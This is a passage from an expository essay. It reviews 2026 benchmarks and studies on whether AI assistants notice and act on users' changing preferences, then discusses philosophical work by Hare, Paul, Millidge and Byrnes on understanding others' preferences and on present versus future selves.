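In the easiest version of the first task, preferences never change. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, generated conversations for 100 simulated users and found that language models followed the users' preferences less well as the conversations got longer and the wording less direct. They also found that multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability. If a user dislikes something, the wrong options may all contain it, so a model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user. When the models had to judge one option at a time, their scores fell closer to chance.

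AI assistants can also have difficulty with changed preferences even when the user announces the change. In one test in *When Context Changes* (2026), a simulated user states a new preference and later mentions the old one, making clear that it is out of date. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, still gave the old preference 14.8 per cent of the time, and 36.7 per cent when the old preference was mentioned closer to the question. GPT-4o never gave the old preference.

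Acting on an updated preference is harder than reporting it. *UserToolBench* (2026) had models carry out tasks with software tools for ten simulated users whose preferences had changed. GPT-5.4 got the whole sequence of actions right 30 per cent of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38 per cent and GLM-5 49 per cent. Any mistake counts as a failure in this test, so the scores don't measure how often the models used an old preference.

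### Life events and unstated preferences

*HorizonBench* focuses on the second task. Real conversations don't record what a person wants or when it changed, so the paper uses simulated ones. A program first sets what a simulated user prefers and when those preferences change, then a language model writes six months of conversation to match.

The program links related preferences, so a change of diet can affect a user's choice of restaurant and then her plans with friends. Each life event has a 15 per cent chance of changing the user's preferences. When one does, a language model invents the event and new values for two to five linked preferences. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without saying what she now prefers. She may express a new preference in later conversations, but the event is often the only evidence of it.

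One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she finds the assistant's stories comforting. During the autumn her restaurant burns down, her community helps her rebuild it, and she wins a national award. By the end of November, according to the program's record, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The model being tested must choose among five replies: a story, a three-step plan, questions to reflect on, a list of quick tips, and sympathy. All five suit the moment, but only the plan matches her current preference, and the story matches her old one.

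The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 users, and 59 per cent of them concern a preference that has changed. Each history is about as long as a 400-page book. The researchers tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8 per cent right, and the average was 26.3 per cent. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

### Scoring worse than chance

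Models can score below chance because of how the researchers selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong, which left 4,245 of the 45,006 candidates. This removed questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, for example by picking the odd one out.

However, it also removed questions whose right answer was the obvious guess. Suppose most models would guess that a nervous speaker wants quick tips. If Chen had wanted quick tips, the five models would probably have got the question right, and the researchers would have dropped it. The obvious guess therefore tends to be wrong on the remaining questions, so a model that relies on it does worse than one that picks at random. GPT-5 scored only 15.4 per cent even on preferences that had not changed.

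When the researchers instead kept every question that at least three of the five models got wrong, the average score was 38.9 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7 per cent. Its 52.8 per cent on the main benchmark therefore doesn't mean it would misjudge nearly half of ordinary requests.

All 25 models in the benchmark did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.3 per cent on changed preferences and 54.8 on unchanged ones. The models often fail to find or apply a preference that has stayed the same, so most of their errors have little to do with change.

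When the models answer wrongly, they also choose the reply that fits the old preference more often than chance. If they spread their errors evenly over the four wrong replies, 25 per cent would fall on that one. All 25 models exceeded this, with an average of 29.2 per cent. Since they got about three-quarters of these questions wrong, the excess is roughly 3 answers in every 100, about the same size as the gap. Like projection bias, this error gives too much weight to an earlier preference, although here the preference is someone else's.

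The lean toward the old preference is much stronger in the histories written by OpenAI's o3 than in those written by the other two language models. The old preference accounted for 38.2 per cent of wrong answers in o3's histories, compared with 25.7 and 24.6 per cent in the other two sets. Almost all of the excess therefore comes from o3's histories, which supply under a quarter of the questions. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences is more reliable evidence, because it was between 2.5 and 2.9 points in all three sets.

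In a separate set of shorter histories, the researchers asked about preferences users had expressed within the previous two weeks. The gap grew to 5.7 points, so months-old evidence was not the only cause of the models' errors.

### Finding the evidence and drawing the conclusion

A model might still miss a change because it can't find the conversations that matter in such a long history. To test this, the researchers asked two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about changed preferences and gave them only the relevant conversations. This cut the typical history from 117,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 5,300. In another version, they also added one sentence in which the user states the new preference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

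| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help either model, but stating the change added 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. In 109 questions, the life event was the only evidence of the change. Given the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra answered 20.2 per cent of these correctly and Gemini 4 Argon answered 51.4 per cent correctly. Gemini 4 Argon can therefore often infer a preference the user has never stated, at least for users invented by a language model.

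The researchers also tested whether adding an unrelated sentence would help. A remark about clearing out an email inbox made no real difference to GPT-6 Astra's score but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points. A sentence that conveyed the new preference without naming it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 16.9 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 6.7. GPT-6 Astra clearly benefited from the information itself, but the evidence for Gemini 4 Argon is weaker.

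Even when the change was stated, GPT-6 Astra got about half the questions wrong. Some of these errors may be due to the replies themselves, since each of the two models matched the program's record only about 82 per cent of the time when asked which preference a single reply expressed.

Memory tools did not solve the problem either. Many of them search the history for passages that resemble the current question, so they can miss news of a baby when the user asks about holidays. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of questions, compared with 22.1 per cent expected from picking conversations at random. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1 to 42.2 per cent when it used this search instead of the full history.

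A memory system can instead record which preferences still hold. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write short records about a user. Each record gives a claim, its evidence, the situations it applies to, and whether it is active, superseded or retracted. For example, an order for oat milk "this time only" would not affect later orders. On two other benchmarks, this method beat the other memory systems tested.

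Such labels help only if the model that writes them detects the change. *HorizonBench* also instructed GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to take notes on the relevant conversations and record any preference that had changed and why. They scored 21.5 and 42.0 per cent when answering from their notes, worse than when they read the conversations themselves.

### Would a real person have changed?

A language model invented the life events in these histories and their effects, so the "right" answer is partly one model's guess about people. To check these guesses, the researchers asked three people 60 questions. For each question, they saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, then chose the new preference from five options. The majority choice matched the language model's answer 86.7 per cent of the time. Their task was easier than that of the models being tested, because they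 knew which preference to think about. All 60 preferences had changed, so they may also have learned to rule out the old one. Still, they would not have agreed with the model's answers so often if the new preferences were arbitrary.

People can agree on how a preference would change even when it is unlikely to change, so the researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences about things such as spicy food, crowds, risk and planning. They also named something new they expected to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they said whether they had done it and rated the six again.

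The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5 per cent of the 470 events that had happened or were under way changed preferences. A one-point threshold would raise that share to 69.6 per cent, and a four-point threshold would lower it to 6.6 per cent.

The events that counted moved an average of 2.6 of their six ratings that far. The chance that an event counted and moved any particular rating that far was therefore about 0.175 × 2.6/6, or 8 per cent. The true chance of such a move is somewhat higher, because this figure leaves out events that moved only one rating or all six. Even so, an assistant that heard about one of these events and kept the old preference would usually have been right. Leaning towards the old preference is a mistake on the benchmark's questions about changed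 preferences, but it could be sensible with real users, depending on the event. A planned outing presumably changes people less than a fire or a promotion.

Some of the ratings might have changed anyway. Comparing events that happened with events that people cancelled would help show whether they would have, but the researchers left cancelled events out of their estimate. The participants were also an unusual group, since almost all were under 40 and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training.

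Another small study, *DRACULA* (2026), found that people's choices can change without any major life event. Eighteen users of an AI research tool chose again which steps it should take on their earlier requests. Their new choices matched their old ones with a score of about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. One user had first wanted a report to define fall detection for its audience. An assistant that relied on this choice would have got the second one wrong, because the user, now thinking of reading the report rather than sharing it, already knew what a fall was and dropped the definition.

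### Moods and other passing states

Some states that affect what a person wants from an assistant last only an hour. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who writes to a professor in a panic one day and with confidence another. A good professor would give the student much the same information both times but adjust the tone.

They first tried to measure how much people vary. They took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum, and used software to score every post on 26 traits, values and attitudes. Differences between posts by the same person accounted for 72 to 74 per cent of the variation, and differences between people accounted for the rest.

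As *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out, the larger share of the variation includes measurement noise, possibly a lot of it. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates their estimate of the differences between people. The average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score. If the scores were pure noise, the simplest calculation would therefore attribute (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 25 per cent, of the variation to differences between people, which is almost what they found. Their two scoring methods also barely agreed on individual traits, with an average correlation of 0.06. The scores contain some information (posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism, for instance), but they are weak evidence that a person's state matters more than their character.

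The researchers then tested whether language models respond to a user's state. They gave GPT-4o and two smaller models 127 questions, either with no description of the user or with one of six descriptions, such as distressed and vulnerable or driven and assertive. Adding a description changed the models' answers, but the answers differed little from one description to another. The researchers call the models "state-blind".

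This result has limits. The descriptions made the user's state explicit, so the experiment tested whether the models would act on it, not whether they could infer it. Of the 127 questions, 77 came from a set about public opinion around the world, where a good answer may not depend much on the user's mood. The researchers also compared answers by their overall meaning, which could miss the change of tone they recommend. All three models are now old.

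They also tested three reward models, the programs that score replies when developers train a language model. Each scored the same replies with and without the descriptions of the user. Describing the user as distressed raised the scores from one reward model by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered those from the other two by 1.08 and 1.12. Harry and colleagues argue that a reply should get the same score whoever the user is, but if its worth depends on the user's state, its score should too. GPT-4o wrote these replies without any description of the user, so lower scores for ignoring the user's distress could be correct. The disagreement between the reward models is more worrying, because a language model trained with one of them would learn something different from one trained with another.

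### When the assistant is unsure

If an assistant suspects that a preference has changed, it can ask. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied whether models ask when they should. In one of their examples, a user who has said she likes savoury food starts trying nearby bakeries and eventually tells the assistant that she now enjoys sweet things.

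The researchers first asked people which replies they preferred. People chose the reply that simply acted on a preference 90 per cent of the time when the preference was settled, but only 8.5 per cent of the time when it was uncertain. In uncertain cases, they mostly preferred replies that asked a question, checked whether the preference still held or offered several options. The researchers then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on simulated conversations. The table gives the average percentage of suitable replies.

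| | Settled preference | Uncertain preference | Revised preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from four replies | 90.3 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| Writing a reply | 83.1 | 36.9 | 47.9 |

Random guessing would select a suitable reply half the time, because two of the four were suitable. The models could usually recognise a good reply, but they tended to act on the old preference when they wrote their own. When the researchers told them which approach to take, they followed it 95 per cent of the time, so the difficulty was in choosing that approach themselves.

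The scores for written replies may slightly understate how well the assistants did. The researchers judged each reply by its main approach, and many replies that acted on the old preference also included a question. A user who gets a savoury suggestion and a question about whether she would like something sweet might be quite happy with that reply.

Asking users what they want is also only as reliable as their answers. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people often said concerns such as quality determined when they wanted AI help with emails, but those concerns did not predict which emails they wanted help with. The paper suggests that people find it more respectable to say an email was urgent than to admit they wanted to avoid the effort. A real user's account of what she now wants may therefore be wrong, unlike the sentence that helped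 the models in *HorizonBench*, which was always true.

### Predicting where tastes are heading

Recommenders, the programs that choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, seem the most likely place to find tests of the third task. Many use a person's history to predict what she will do next. For example, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asks models to rank 16 social media posts so that the one the user is about to engage with comes first. This was especially difficult for the models. *Textual User Taste* (2026) has a model pick out a song that a listener played in a later period. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) updates a language model after each batch of a user's activity and scores it on the next batch.

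These tests require a program to predict behaviour, but not necessarily a change in taste. If a listener likes the same music next month, a program that assumes her taste will never change can do very well. To test the third task, researchers would have to look separately at people whose tastes later changed and check whether the program had predicted the change.

The data can also make such changes hard to identify. The histories in *PersonaMem-v3* come from real activity on Meta's platforms, but to protect privacy, each "user" is a sample from the pooled records of about ten people with overlapping interests. If a user seems to lose interest in running and take up cooking, the history might have switched from one person's records to another's.

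Some recommenders model changes in taste directly. *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) splits a long history at the points where a person's tastes seem to shift, which helps a recommender estimate what the person likes now. The method improved the accuracy of all three recommenders tested with it.

*MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) tries to predict how people's tastes will change. Its program summarises each month of a person's Amazon reviews, extrapolates to the next month and uses the result to rank products. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.0643 for 99,355 people, while the best existing method, which makes no explicit forecast, scored 0.0641. Bae did not test the program with only the forecast removed. But removing the division into months, which the forecast depends on, lowered the score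 only to 0.0633, so the forecast can't have helped much.

The program also assumes that tastes keep moving in the same direction, which suits someone gradually switching from casual to formal clothes. Bae warns that it may do worse for people whose tastes change with the seasons. It would have the same trouble with anyone whose preferences depend on a state that comes and goes, such as hunger.

The survey in *HorizonBench* provides more direct evidence about forecasting because participants predicted their own later ratings. The paper does not report how accurate these predictions were, but it notes that projection bias would make them flatter than the later ratings.

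Flat forecasts alone would not prove that people are biased, however. Someone who knows that her tastes will change, but not in which direction, may sensibly predict no change, and her ratings will still move more than her forecasts. A better test would use ratings that were unusually high or low for the person who gave them. If forecasts made at those times are closer to the unusual ratings, on average, than the later ratings are, people are projecting their present tastes. A language model could make the same forecasts from a person's earlier ratings and planned experience, and researchers could then compare its errors with the person's.

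## Does fully understanding a preference require sharing it?

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare argued that nobody can fully know another person's preference without acquiring an equally strong preference about what should happen to themselves if they were in that person's place. An assistant might work out from a woman's messages that she no longer wants long walking holidays, and find her a flat with a kitchen, without wanting anything for itself or for her. Most people would say that it knows what she prefers, but Hare would consider its knowledge incomplete.

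If Hare was right, the packer who estimates her afternoon thirst but has no wish to relieve it does not fully understand that thirst. Likewise, a machine that predicts people's choices but has no preference about how they turn out does not fully understand those people's preferences.

### What Hare claimed

Hare wanted to derive utilitarianism from the meaning of moral words. He held that someone who says "I ought to do this to him" must accept the same treatment for herself if she were in his situation. His situation includes his body, beliefs and desires (Rabinowicz 2009, *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*). So she has to ask what she would want if she were him, and Hare thought that knowing the answer changes what she wants now.

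The philosopher Allan Gibbard named this step the principle of conditional reflection. As Rabinowicz states it, anyone who fully knows what she would prefer in a hypothetical case must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. Suppose a driver wants to move a stranger's bicycle to make room for her car, and the stranger would mind with a strength of 3. If she fully knows this, she must now object, with a strength of 3, to anyone moving the bicycle in the imagined case where she is its owner, though she can still want to move the real bicycle.

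Hare thought this followed from the meaning of "I". Someone who calls a person "I", even in imagination, picks that person out and also expresses a concern for satisfying that person's preferences. On this view, if she says "that would be me, and I would hate it, but I don't mind", she has not fully understood that it would be her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* questions whether fully understanding a preference logically requires sharing it. If being Napoleon is a possible situation like any other, it is hard to see how the meaning of a word could determine anyone's attitude to it. A person can also imagine what it was like to be Napoleon at Waterloo, and feel torn about who should win, without supposing that she might have been him.

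### Two students waiting

Rabinowicz tests the principle on a teacher who has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, at no fixed time. The weather is beautiful, so the teacher would rather cycle to the office than drive, with a strength of +4. The students have already arrived and would rather not wait, so they oppose his cycling with strengths of −3 and −2. The sum is −1, so a preference utilitarian tells him to drive.

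Conditional reflection implies that the teacher who fully understands his students has three preferences of his own. He favours cycling as things are (+4), but opposes it for the case where he is John (−3) and for the case where he is Mary (−2).

But these preferences don't conflict. If he cycles, he satisfies the first and frustrates neither of the others, because they concern situations in which he is somebody else. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem and credits it to the philosophers Schueler and Persson. To get the teacher to drive, Hare needs a further premise, that a moral judgement must be the same for all three situations, and also a way of combining the numbers. The result depends on the method. If he compares the +4 with the −3 and the −2 separately, the +4 is larger each time and he cycles, but if he averages all three he gets −1/3 and drives.

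Hare, who had been a prisoner of war on the Burma railway, described a grimmer case of this kind in an unpublished paper of 1949–50. He imagined an interpreter trying to persuade a camp commander not to send sick prisoners out to work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare wrote that the interpreter could show the commander exactly what he was choosing, and after that could only leave him to choose. Under conditional reflection, a commander who fully understood would strongly prefer that he not be sent out if he were a sick prisoner. He could have that preference and still send the prisoners out, because he is not one of them.

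Zeno Vendler proposed a way to restore the conflict. In his view, a teacher who imagines being John is considering the same situation from John's perspective, not a different situation. The teacher's preferences would then all concern one real bicycle ride and could conflict. Rabinowicz replies that this removes the teacher's reason for adopting John's preference. Concern for themselves leads people to endorse what they would want in imagined cases, and on Vendler's account the teacher is no longer imagining that anything happens to himself.

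### Wanting what a sadist wants

Conditional reflection also seems false for some preferences. A kind person may know that if she were a sadist, she would want to cause pain. Rabinowicz observes that this knowledge does not make her want to cause pain in that case. If anything, she hopes that somebody would stop her.

Hare's defenders could restrict the principle to preferences that are not corrupt or distorted, which would include the students' wish not to be kept waiting but exclude the sadist's wish. But the kind person has to understand the sadist's preference before she can decide that it is distorted. If she can understand it well enough to reject it, understanding doesn't require sharing, at least in that case. A calm smoker who regards his craving as an affliction is in much the same position. He may learn exactly how strong it will be, perhaps from a record of his past behaviour,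 and want only to resist it.

A restricted principle may even lead people to adopt preferences that nobody has. *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (Daskal, 2019) defends a restricted version of Hare's argument and considers people who fail to recognise their own worth, perhaps because of how others have conditioned them. Someone putting herself in their place might have to give their interests more weight than they do. That may be the right way to treat a servant who has learned to think that her comfort counts for nothing, but it means correcting her preferences rather than knowing them.

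A different reply keeps the principle for all preferences but makes it less demanding. Hare sometimes wrote as though a person who imagines being someone else need only want that person's preferences satisfied other things being equal. The kind person would then acquire a small preference for cruelty in the imagined case, but her horror at what happens to the victim would outweigh it. This is hard to test, since a preference that is always outweighed looks from outside like no preference at all. One could remove the victim by asking her whether she would want her sadistic self to enjoy a film of faked cruelty. Some people would say yes, since it hurts nobody. Others would find the enjoyment itself repellent, yet they still seem to understand what the sadist wants.

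Rabinowicz suggests that conditional reflection may be a requirement of rationality rather than a truth about what words mean. A person could then understand a preference and not share it, but that would be irrational. There is a precedent in the theory of belief, where Bas van Fraassen showed that someone whose present beliefs don't match what she knows she would believe in some situation can be led to accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money.

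Preferences seem to allow a similar trick. Suppose a hungry person has a bottle of water set aside for tomorrow, when she will be thirsty, but judges everything by her present tastes. Bread is worth 10 to her and water 3, so she pays 1 to exchange the bottle for a loaf. Tomorrow, bread is worth 2 and water 10, so she pays 1 to trade back. She ends up with the same bottle and 2 poorer. She could avoid the loss by foreseeing the second trade and refusing the first, but only by letting her later preference influence what she does now.

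This argument doesn't help Hare with other people's preferences. As Rabinowicz points out, the bets work only if the person gives the situation some chance of happening, and the chance that she will occupy exactly someone else's position is zero. So this argument gives a hungry person a practical reason to take account of her own later thirst, but not a stranger's.

### Wanting now and wanting later

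The word "share" is ambiguous in a way that matters for the packer. Hare classified preferences by when a person has them and which time they are about. If the packer wants a sandwich immediately, her preference is now-for-now. If in the morning she wants to have water later on the ridge, her preference is now-for-then. The preference for water that she will have when she is thirsty on the ridge is then-for-then.

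Applied to her own future, conditional reflection requires her to want, in the morning, to have water on the ridge as strongly as she will want it when she gets there. She doesn't have to be thirsty in the morning to do that. She needs only an accurate estimate and some concern for how her afternoon goes. She then has a preference about her thirst without yet having the preference that thirst will give her.

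If she has projection bias, she will want the afternoon's water less strongly than Hare's principle implies. Her case doesn't contradict the principle, because it applies only to people who fully know what they would prefer, and she doesn't. An agent that follows the present-reward rule is harder for Hare to explain, because it can predict exactly what it will prefer tomorrow and still ignore that preference.

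A now-for-then preference can also oppose the later one. In March, a keen walker may insist on a strenuous holiday in August even though she correctly predicts that she will want to rest by then. Hare handled such cases by requiring everyone always to have an overriding preference for satisfying their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible, so the walker's March preference would give way. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that this requirement can easily look ad hoc. Whichever preference should prevail, the walker seems to understand her August preference well enough to know that she is overriding it.

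### Knowing without being moved

People have many preferences they never feel. A man may always take the aisle seat without noticing a desire for it. Hare wrote that we have not fully represented another person's situation unless we feel their preference as intensely as they do. This is plausible for pain, but the man in the aisle seat has no feeling for anyone else to match. Knowing his preference means knowing what he would choose, and perhaps what he would give up for it, and someone could learn that from a list of his bookings.

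Other preferences are easier to understand by simulation, in which someone uses her own mind as a model of another person's. She need not adopt the preferences she simulates. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes uses the term "empathetic simulation" for a mental operation that can come with any motivation or with none. His example is a person who is very good at imagining herself in someone else's position and uses this skill to capture and torture them. In a milder case, a reader replying to Byrnes describes turning a strategy game around at the last minute and chuckling at the opponent's imagined dismay, which the reader has to represent in order to enjoy.

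Programs can use the same shortcut. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues propose EMOTE, a method in which a learning agent uses its own values to model how another agent values its actions. If the first agent likes green balls, it can treat the second agent's liking for red balls as the counterpart of its own. This lets it work out a reward function for the other agent while it continues to collect green balls.

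*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested whether knowing about a need leads an agent to act on it. One simulated agent could walk to a supply of food and either eat it or carry it to a partner that had no other way to get food. The agent's reward came from keeping its own energy near an ideal level. Both agents showed outward signs of their energy, as a tired animal does. The first agent learned how its own signs related to its own energy, then used this to estimate its partner's energy from its partner's signs. The table shows how long both agents stayed alive, averaged over 20 runs.

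| The first agent | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Knows the partner's need | 342 |
| Gets reward for reducing the partner's need | 2,147 |
| Both | 2,812 |

A partner that starts at its ideal level and gets no food lasts about 333 steps, so the agent that only knew about the need seems to have done almost nothing about it. This is unsurprising, because its reward didn't depend on the partner, but it is a clear example of an agent estimating a need accurately without acting on it.

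Conversely, the second agent's reward depended on its partner's need, but its policy had no information about how great that need was at any moment. In a simpler version of the task, agents like this passed food to the partner very often, whether or not it was hungry, while agents that also knew about the need gave food more selectively. The margins of error for the last two figures in the table overlap, so the benefit of knowing is less certain there. Still, an agent can evidently be motivated by a need without knowing much about it.

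The agents that helped also had a preference about the partner's actual hunger, which conditional reflection does not provide. Yoshida and Man gave the partner's hunger half the weight of the agent's own. Hare's principle would give an agent only a preference about being fed if it were the partner. Like the camp commander, the agent could have that preference and still let the partner starve.

Hare could answer that the agent in the first row doesn't fully know its partner's need. But he would need evidence for this besides its failure to help. Otherwise, "fully know" would simply mean "know and be moved", and the principle would be true by definition. It would then have no bearing on how well an unmoved system can predict what people will choose or how much they will value it. A system can predict preferences accurately without sharing them, but to act for people's benefit it also needs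 a motive, which a more accurate estimate won't supply.

### What nobody can value beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some preferences are inaccessible for a different reason. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she considers a person deciding whether to have a first child by thinking about what it would be like. She concludes that a decision made this way can't be rational, whichever option the person chooses.

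Paul's argument starts from a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every scientific fact about colour. When she first sees something red, she still learns what it is like to see red. Paul adds that, before leaving the room, Mary can't know whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, or how strongly, so she can't put a value on it. According to Paul, a person without children is in the same position because nothing in her life so far is close enough to having a child of her own. Such an experience is "epistemically transformative", meaning it teaches a person something she could not have learned in any other way. It may also be "personally transformative", meaning it changes what she cares about.

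On the standard theory, choosing rationally means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option and taking the option with the highest total. Someone who can't assign the values can't do this calculation. Paul argues that rules for choosing under ignorance don't help, because they still require values even though they don't require probabilities. A cautious diner can pick the dish whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if she knows roughly how bad each dish might be. If she has never tasted Vegemite or anything like it, describing the outcomes as "delicious" and "disgusting" won't tell her how good or bad they would be.

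This is a stronger claim than projection bias, which leaves the packer with a reasonable if skewed estimate. Paul argues that a prospective parent has no reasonable estimate at all, and that even if she guessed a value that turned out to be right, it was not rational for her to assign it.

*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that new experiences partly resemble familiar ones, which gives people partial knowledge of the new ones. This is often enough to judge rationally how likely they are to find an experience more or less desirable. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that parenthood will be worth 10 to her, a 30 per cent chance that it will be worth 4 and a 20 per cent chance that it will be worth −5. Its expected value is 5 + 1.2 − 1 = 5.2, which she can compare with that of staying childless. Paul would ask what justifies those figures, since Paul thinks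 that looking after a niece is too unlike having one's own child to count as evidence. This may be the weakest part of Paul's case, because a person who finds a weekend with a niece unbearable has surely learned something, if not very much, about how she would find parenthood.

The answer also depends on what the person needs to know. Paul is right that no description will tell someone what Vegemite tastes like. But to decide whether to try it, she needs to know how much she is likely to enjoy it, and other people can give her evidence about that. If 95 of 100 people who share her tastes in food hate Vegemite, she has good reason to expect to hate it too. Similarly, dialysis patients rated their lives higher than healthy people expected. A healthy person who adopted the patients' rating would have a better-supported estimate than she could get by imagining life on dialysis, though she still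 wouldn't know what it feels like. Such averages help less when people differ widely. As Paul notes, some new parents are elated and others become depressed, and a person can't learn from an average which she will be.

Other changes happen gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love, which can transform someone little by little, although no single smile or cup of coffee does. At each stage, the person may be able to imagine the next one fairly well, even if she could never have imagined the final stage when she was at the first.

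Paul limits her argument to choices based on what an experience would be like, and she repeats that limit in *Transformative Choice* (2015), her response to critics. She also allows that people can sometimes rationally choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become.

Her argument therefore doesn't count against a system that has learned from thousands of parents how people's lives tend to go, because the system relies on evidence that a prospective parent lacks rather than on imagining its own future. But the prospective parent can't check the system's estimate by asking herself whether it feels right. Having had an experience doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since smokers who were not craving underestimated craving, a state they had been in many times.

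### Would a value for oneself extend to others?

Even if understanding a preference doesn't require sharing it, understanding might still lead to sharing in some minds. Millidge, one of the researchers behind reward bases, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that this happens by default in mammals and might happen in some machines.

Millidge notes that a brain can't experience the reward for every situation, so it has to generalise. One part of the brain learns a model of the world, which represents each situation as a pattern of activity. Another part learns from past rewards to predict how rewarding a given pattern will be. A good model of the world uses much of the same pattern for "I am in pain" as for "she is in pain", because it would be wasteful to learn every concept twice. Once the brain has learned that the first is bad, it may predict that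 the second is bad too, even though all its rewards are selfish. Millidge calls this a kind of misgeneralisation, and thinks that evolution later strengthened it in some cases and suppressed it in others.

Byrnes replies that learning would soon correct the mistake. Suppose a small child gets a reward of 10 from a hug and at first predicts a reward of 8 from seeing someone else get one, but no reward arrives. If each such disappointment halves the prediction, it falls to 0.5 after the child has seen four hugs. Byrnes accepts that this sort of spillover may happen briefly in early childhood, but he doesn't think it could explain why adults care about each other.

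The outcome depends on how finely the learner can tell situations apart. Suppose a learner can only estimate value by adding together a constant, a number for "there is a hug" and a number for "it involves me". If it meets all four combinations equally often, and only its own hugs are rewarding, with a reward of 10, the best-fitting numbers will value other people's hugs at 2.5 and its own at 7.5, however long it learns. A learner that can also store a separate number for "a hug for me" will learn all four values correctly, including zero for other people's hugs.

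Byrnes thinks human brains can obviously draw such distinctions. Tofu and feta look alike, and people pick up both with a fork, but liking tofu doesn't make any adult like feta. The difference between eating tofu and watching a friend eat it is at least as clear, since only eating it relieves hunger.

Byrnes used the example of chocolate to raise a similar objection under Millidge's post, and Millidge agreed that people often do lose empathy with age and repeated exposure. He suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain may have some way of checking whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then providing a real reward or punishment. Byrnes later called this answer a bit vague. He wrote that if evolution supplied a specific mechanism that stops learning from correcting the spillover, the discussion should focus on what that mechanism is. Byrnes agrees that the original overlap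 exists and that evolved social instincts may make use of it, but he and Millidge still differ over how much it contributes.

One of Byrnes's readers suggested that no special mechanism is needed if kindness nearly always benefits the person who is kind, since a child who learns this could stay kind as an adult. Byrnes doubts that such a habit would outlast the reason for it. As a child, he didn't drive because it was illegal and dangerous for him, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough.

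Either an automatic overlap or an evolved drive would explain the evidence from animals. Millidge cites experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. He also cites a brain-imaging study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, who at first responded to suffering on both sides and then suppressed the response to the other side's. Yoshida and Man's results don't settle the question either. Their agents helped when the researchers had built the partner's need into their reward, while the agents that merely knew about the need received it as a separate input, which made it easy to tell apart from their own. A better test would be to train agents purely on their own rewards, let them build their own representations of themselves and others, and see whether any concern for the others survived long experience.

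Even if Millidge is right, the effect depends on the machine and the person having similar rewards to begin with. One reader worried that machines will have too little in common with people for the effect to occur, and Millidge agreed that much depends on how a machine represents itself. A household assistant that never eats, for example, has not learned to value its own meals, so it has no such value that could extend to its user's meals.

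## Whose wishes should count when present and future selves disagree?

Suppose a household assistant could forecast its user's wishes perfectly. In March, it knows that she loves long walking holidays but will want short trips once her baby arrives. If she asks it then to book a holiday for August, it still has to decide which wish to serve. She faces the same decision when she plans her own life, and philosophers have mostly studied that version.

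### Hunger, craving and parenthood

Some disagreements between present and future selves are only apparent. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines liking lemon sorbet best on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream best on Fridays. If a friend offers on Monday to bring a tub on Friday, the sensible answer is chocolate. The person wants to enjoy the ice cream on both days, and only the flavour they enjoy most changes. The packer's hunger is similar. She wants bread this afternoon only if she will still like it then, so when she learns that she won't, she has no reason to insist on her present taste.

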